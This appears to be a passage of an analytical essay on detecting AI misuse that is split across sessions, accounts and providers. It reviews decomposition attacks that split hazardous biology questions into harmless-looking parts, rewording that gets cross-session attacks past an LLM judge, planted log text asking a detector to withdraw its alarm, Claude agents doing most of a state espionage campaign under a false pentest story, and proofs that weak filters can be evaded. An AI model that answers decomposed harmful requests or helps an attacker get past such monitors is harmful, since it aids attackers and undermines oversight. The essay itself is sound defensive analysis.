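Suppose that A and B are each acceptable but no user may have both, and that the detector clears its state when a session ends. Three users hold two sessions each:

| User | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | xxAx | xBxx |
| 2 | xxAx | xxxx |
| 3 | xxxx | xBxx |

Only user 1 breaks the rule, but both of that user's sessions also occur in the harmless users' records. A detector that scores each session separately and takes the highest score must therefore flag user 2 or user 3 whenever it flags user 1. A detector could enforce the rule by storing two bits per account across sessions, to record which parts the account has sent. This fails if user 1 sends B from a second account, because each account then looks like a harmless user with one part. It also fails if user 1 sends B to another company's model.

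The detector can avoid this problem within a session by reading everything in the model's context. That isn't enough across sessions, because the user can combine the two answers without the model, or have another program do it, and the company would have no record of it.

### A benchmark for tasks split between sessions

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this threat in which the attacker has two models. One runs on the attacker's own computer and answers anything, but lacks the knowledge for the task. The other is a stronger commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker's model splits the task into questions that look harmless, the commercial model answers each one separately, and the attacker's model combines the answers. The defender can trace every query to an account across all its sessions and can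 block the account.

The attacker's benefit, called "misuse uplift", is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the commercial model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone. Measuring it requires tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the commercial model refuses. Existing tests didn't meet both conditions. For example, two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test on hazardous subjects.

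The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, then filtered the results in three steps:

1. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, which left 4,042.
2. They kept it only if Claude refused to answer, which left 1,227.
3. They kept it only if the weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 questions in biology.

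The main text describes a starting pool of 4,800 candidates, while an appendix describes three rounds totaling 7,500. By either count, about 1% or fewer were kept. The answer key is based on agreement between models, not on expert judgment, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points.

When asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right because it refused nearly all of them. None of four jailbreak methods raised this above 18.7%, but decomposition raised it to 45.3%. Random guessing on four options would give 25%, so the gain in knowledge is smaller than the gain in the score. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the sub-questions, and a defence that looks for refused requests can't detect those.

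### From suspicious queries to suspicious users

Brown and colleagues first tested whether a detector, Llama Guard 3, could recognise the sub-questions one at a time. Their harmless examples were sub-questions made in the same way from the original WMDP questions, so both groups had the same form and similar subjects. The table gives the detector's AUC.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Jailbreak prompts | Decomposed queries |
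|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on a fifth of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training on the exact type of attack helped, but decomposed queries remained much harder to detect than jailbreaks. The harmless examples are also harder to classify than ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to hazardous biology, so the AUC on real traffic would probably be higher. Most false alarms would still come from researchers and students asking legitimate questions about the subject.

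The simplest defence with memory is a rolling window over the account's latest queries. Brown and colleagues assume that a practical detector can process about 30 queries of 1,000 tokens each. Their window worked when a large share of the attacker's queries were harmful (for example, half), but failed when the attacker added many harmless ones. If a random 1% of queries are harmful, a window of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful query and a 4% chance of containing at least two.

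Their alternative keeps the 30 most suspicious queries from the account's whole history. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each query as it arrives. A language model then reads the 30 stored queries, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If it judges the user harmful, the service refuses all further requests.

This memory helps only if the parts look at least slightly suspicious. Suppose it has 30 places, and a history of 400 queries contains four harmful ones. With an AUC of 0.76, an average of about 95 of the 396 harmless queries (24%) score higher than a given harmful one. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, about a third of the harmful queries still get a place, while a rolling window of the same size would hold only 7.5% of them. If the two groups also had the same average score, the ranked memory would hold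 7.5% too.

With the ranked memory, the AUC of the trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 for single queries to 0.79 for users, while that of the larger Llama 3 70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to learn from text in its context. Their explanation suggests that storing the parts helps little if the detector can't connect them.

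They also report precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks:

| Harmful share of an attacker's queries | Single queries | Ranked memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues take the steady figures in the last column as evidence that the memory withstands dilution, but the figures may mostly reflect the proportion of attackers among the test users. The paper describes test histories of at most 400 queries. If one query in 4,000 is harmful, more than 90% of the attackers with such histories have sent no harmful query. A detector could then catch 90% of attackers only by flagging at least 89% of harmless users too, and its precision would depend mostly on the proportion of attackers. Unless the histories behind the table were longer, the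 lower rows provide little evidence about the memory. The middle column also isn't directly comparable with the last, because it counts queries rather than users.

The AUC figures are therefore better evidence that memory helps. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who adds enough harmless queries can cause many false alarms with every classifier they tried. The table's "FPR" figures always equal one minus precision, so they measure the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of harmless users the detector flags.

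### Reading all the sessions at once

A detector could instead read every session in full. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this approach with two others on a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. The benchmark has two sets of 54 synthetic scenarios. Each scenario involves an AI agent with a fixed role and limits, such as a customer support assistant that must never share credentials. Each set has 26 scenarios with an attack, 14 with ordinary work, and 14 with harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

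An attack scenario has 22 to 40 messages, one per session, and about four of them belong to the attack. In the first set, at least one session in every attack looks suspicious on its own. For the second set, a language model reworded each suspicious session up to six times, stopping once a judge no longer flagged it. The rewording kept concrete details such as file paths. The harmless scenarios are the same in both sets.

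Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if it flags any session. It is also the judge that guided the rewording.
- The full-log reader reads all the messages in chronological order and gives one verdict.
- The memory reader gets at most 50 items, which a separate program selects and ranks.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, reworded set | Ordinary work flagged | Attack-like work flagged |
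|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge's drop is unsurprising, because the rewording was designed to get past it. The full-log reader's score fell almost as much, from 88% to 50%, although it had every message. Limited context space doesn't explain this, since no log took up more than 14.8% of the model's one-million-token context.

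Azarafrooz gives two explanations. The reworded sessions present each step as authorised work, and both detectors tended to accept that description. There is also dilution. In six reworded scenarios, the session judge still flagged at least one session, but the full-log reader saw the same session among many that looked routine and passed the whole log. In the other direction, the full-log reader caught five of the 12 attacks that the judge missed, where evidence such as a recurring user identity connected the sessions. (The paper says the rewording fully cleared 14 attacks, which doesn't match the 12 that the judge missed.)

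The judge and the full-log reader together caught 19 of the reworded attacks, as many as the memory reader alone. But running both would also combine their false alarms, which include at least nine of the 14 attack-like scenarios.

### How the 50-item memory works

The memory program first learns what ordinary requests look like for each role. A language model writes examples of requests that comply with the role's policy, and the program turns each into an embedding, the same kind of numerical summary that DeepContext uses. It then computes the examples' mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they spread around the mean. For a new message with embedding x, the surprise score is

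s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The program measures each message's distance from ordinary requests, and differences count more in directions where those requests vary little. It then subtracts a threshold set so that 90% of the example requests fall below it. If the result is positive, the program stores the message with that result as its weight. Otherwise, it drops the message. When the memory exceeds 50 items, the program merges the pair for which the squared distance between embeddings, divided by the pair's combined weight, is smallest, and adds their weights. The reader receives the original text of the stored messages, from the highest weight to the lowest.

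The benchmark doesn't test the memory's 50-message limit, however, because no attack log has more than 40 messages. The memory reader's advantage must come from dropping ordinary messages, putting the most surprising ones first, or using a different prompt from the full-log reader's. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the prompt contributed. Giving the full-log reader the same prompt would help answer this.

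In the reworded set, the full-log reader caught only one attack that the memory reader missed, and it involved a change of identity between sessions. The softened wording more likely put the attack's messages below the threshold than out of the top 50, as Azarafrooz suggests, because that log has only 25 messages. Like the ranked memory of Brown and colleagues, this memory loses any part of an attack that looks ordinary.

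The comparison is also small. On the reworded set, the memory reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the full-log reader caught one that the memory reader missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz, the benchmark's only author, works at the security company Intrinsec AI, and the detectors and the rewording model are all Claude models. Azarafrooz calls the prompts first drafts and the results directional, which is fair. The results do show that fitting the full log into the context doesn't guarantee detection.

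Logs can also contain text aimed at the detector. In some of the attacks, the attacker claims in a later session that the earlier ones were part of an authorised drill and asks the detector to withdraw its alarm. The detector cannot check this claim, so the benchmark counts a withdrawn alarm as a missed attack. A detector with memory needs a similar rule against withdrawing alarms because of unverified claims, or an attacker could get the evidence erased by asking.

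### An espionage campaign in separate tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation of this kind. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

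The group's software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task appeared legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The software, not any single conversation, tracked the whole attack and collected results across sessions. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second.

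Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say which detector flagged the activity, whether that detector responded to the requests' content or their volume, or how many accounts the group used. It investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It therefore acted against individual accounts, and it found some of the links between them only during the investigation. The false cover story had also helped the group avoid detection for a time.

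A running total can detect an operation that makes thousands of requests. The attacks in Brown and colleagues' benchmark used at most 12 calls to the commercial model per task, so volume alone would reveal little. GTG-1002 is evidence that account-level monitoring can catch a large, fast operation, but not that it would catch a small, slow one. A company's reports also can't include operations it never noticed.

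Anthropic has continued to analyse misuse by account. A later study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic identified them through automated safeguards and human investigation, then summarised each account's activity. The study includes only cases that Anthropic could assess in detail, so it doesn't show how often such misuse occurs or what share of it the company catches.

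### Several accounts and several companies

If a detector's memory covers only one account, an attacker can defeat it by using several. An attacker with 12 sub-questions can send each from a different account, so the detector has to judge each query alone. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the attacker has to set up each account, perhaps with a new payment method, and that the switching may itself leave unusual patterns. They suggest that companies could make disposable accounts harder to create through stronger identity or payment checks, but leave the design of those checks to others.

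These measures raise the cost of each account, so they work best against operations that need many accounts. An attacker who splits a task into only two parts needs just one extra account. The company could instead look for connections between accounts, such as a shared payment card or queries on closely related subjects at about the same time. That requires comparing each account with many others, and a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even a very low false-alarm rate per pair would produce many false links.

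When an attacker splits a task between companies, no company can see the parts that go to its competitors. Anthropic says it could see only the use of Claude during the GTG-1002 campaign. If one company receives only part A and another only part B, each has a record identical to a harmless user's, and neither can improve its detection without information from the other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing can help another company find an operation that someone has already discovered. It doesn't help when neither company has noticed anything, unless they also exchange information about users whom nobody suspects.

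In the threat model of Brown and colleagues, the attacker's own model runs on the attacker's computer, where it splits up the task and assembles the final answer. The complete request and the complete answer therefore never pass through any company's detector.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter can also fail when it has all the evidence. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model that produces harmful output when given prompts from a second source, and no such filter can tell the two sources apart.

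The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The filter has significantly less computing time than the model.
- The filter's developers can query the model during training, but the filter can't use the model's internals when it screens prompts.
- The filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take little time to create but can't be solved without a long computation.

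The last assumption comes from cryptography and is considered plausible but unproven. Under these conditions, more memory doesn't help, because the attack needs only one prompt. Blocking every prompt the filter can't interpret doesn't help either, because the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret, for example, even a filter with more time than the model can't recognise the harmful prompts, as long as the filter runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they apply only if the model cooperates, whether or not someone built or altered it to do so.

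Checking the model's replies doesn't always solve the problem. The paper gives a similar result for filters that read both the prompt and the reply, even if they have more computing time than the model. The result applies when harm is hard to judge from the text, as in the paper's example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The researchers point out that an output filter is easy to build if harmful replies are easy to recognise.

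The theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the behavior of the model in their proof may be contrived. They respond that security flaws once thought artificial have later caused real losses, and cite a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is against a language model. The theorems also rule out only a guarantee, so a filter that misses some carefully made prompts can still stop most of the attacks people send.

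The condition on computing power is the most relevant to current systems, because operators choose small filters to save computation. It also holds for the small classifier at the first stage of a cascade. A linear probe is outside the theorem, because it reads the activations that the protected model has already computed in interpreting the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a successful probe, though it doesn't show that a probe will succeed.

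The operator could instead use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that the operator would then need a way to make sure the filter itself is safe. If the operator can already trust an equally capable filter, there is also less reason to use the untrusted model at all.

### What does a longer memory cost?

The 30 queries that Brown and colleagues keep for each user come to about 30,000 tokens, or 120 kilobytes of text. A million users would need 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

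The harm to privacy is larger, because a ranked memory keeps the messages that look most suspicious. For a harmless user, these may be questions about an overdose, an abusive partner or a criminal charge. Anyone who stole the file, or obtained it through a court, would have each user's most sensitive-looking messages already sorted. The detector could store flags instead of text, but a flag recording that someone asked about a dangerous subject is still sensitive. Storing only flags also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a reviewer can't check what the user wrote.

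Deletion creates a similar conflict. If the detector's memory of a conversation survives when the user deletes it, the deletion is incomplete, but if the memory is deleted too, an attacker can copy each answer and then delete the conversation. A retention limit has the same effect more slowly, and it sets the length of the window. With a limit of 30 days, the detector can't connect A with B if the user waits 31 days between them.

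Checking identities makes it harder to use many accounts, but it affects every user. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, or without the required documents, may lose access. The company also has to store a link between each person's identity and their conversations, which makes a leak more harmful.

Shared accounts cause false alarms. Suppose 1% of people ask about A in a given month, 1% ask about B, and the two are independent. Only one person in 10,000 asks about both. But if 100 people share an account, the chance that at least one asks about A is 63%, and the chance that the account asks about both A and B is about 40%. A school or a business that connects its own application to the model could easily have that many users behind one account. The model provider would need a separate identifier for each user and would have to trust its customer to supply the right ones.

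A mistake about a user also does more damage than a mistake about a message. When a filter wrongly blocks one message, the user can reword it, but Brown and colleagues' design refuses everything a flagged user sends afterwards. At the 13% to 19% precision they report, the detector flags four to seven harmless users for each attacker it catches. Real services probably have a much smaller share of attackers. With 100 attackers among a million users, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 90 attackers and flag about 10,000 harmless users.

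The risk to a harmless user also grows as they send more queries. After 30 queries, the ranked memory contains everything the user has sent, most of it ordinary. After 3,000, it contains only the most suspicious 1%, and the detector has no record of how much ordinary use surrounded those queries. Brown and colleagues tested histories of up to 400 queries, so their results don't show how people who have used a service for years would fare. The operator could give the detector each user's total number of queries, or compare each user with others who have sent about as many. Either change would make false alarms less likely, but an attacker could exploit both by sending more harmless queries.
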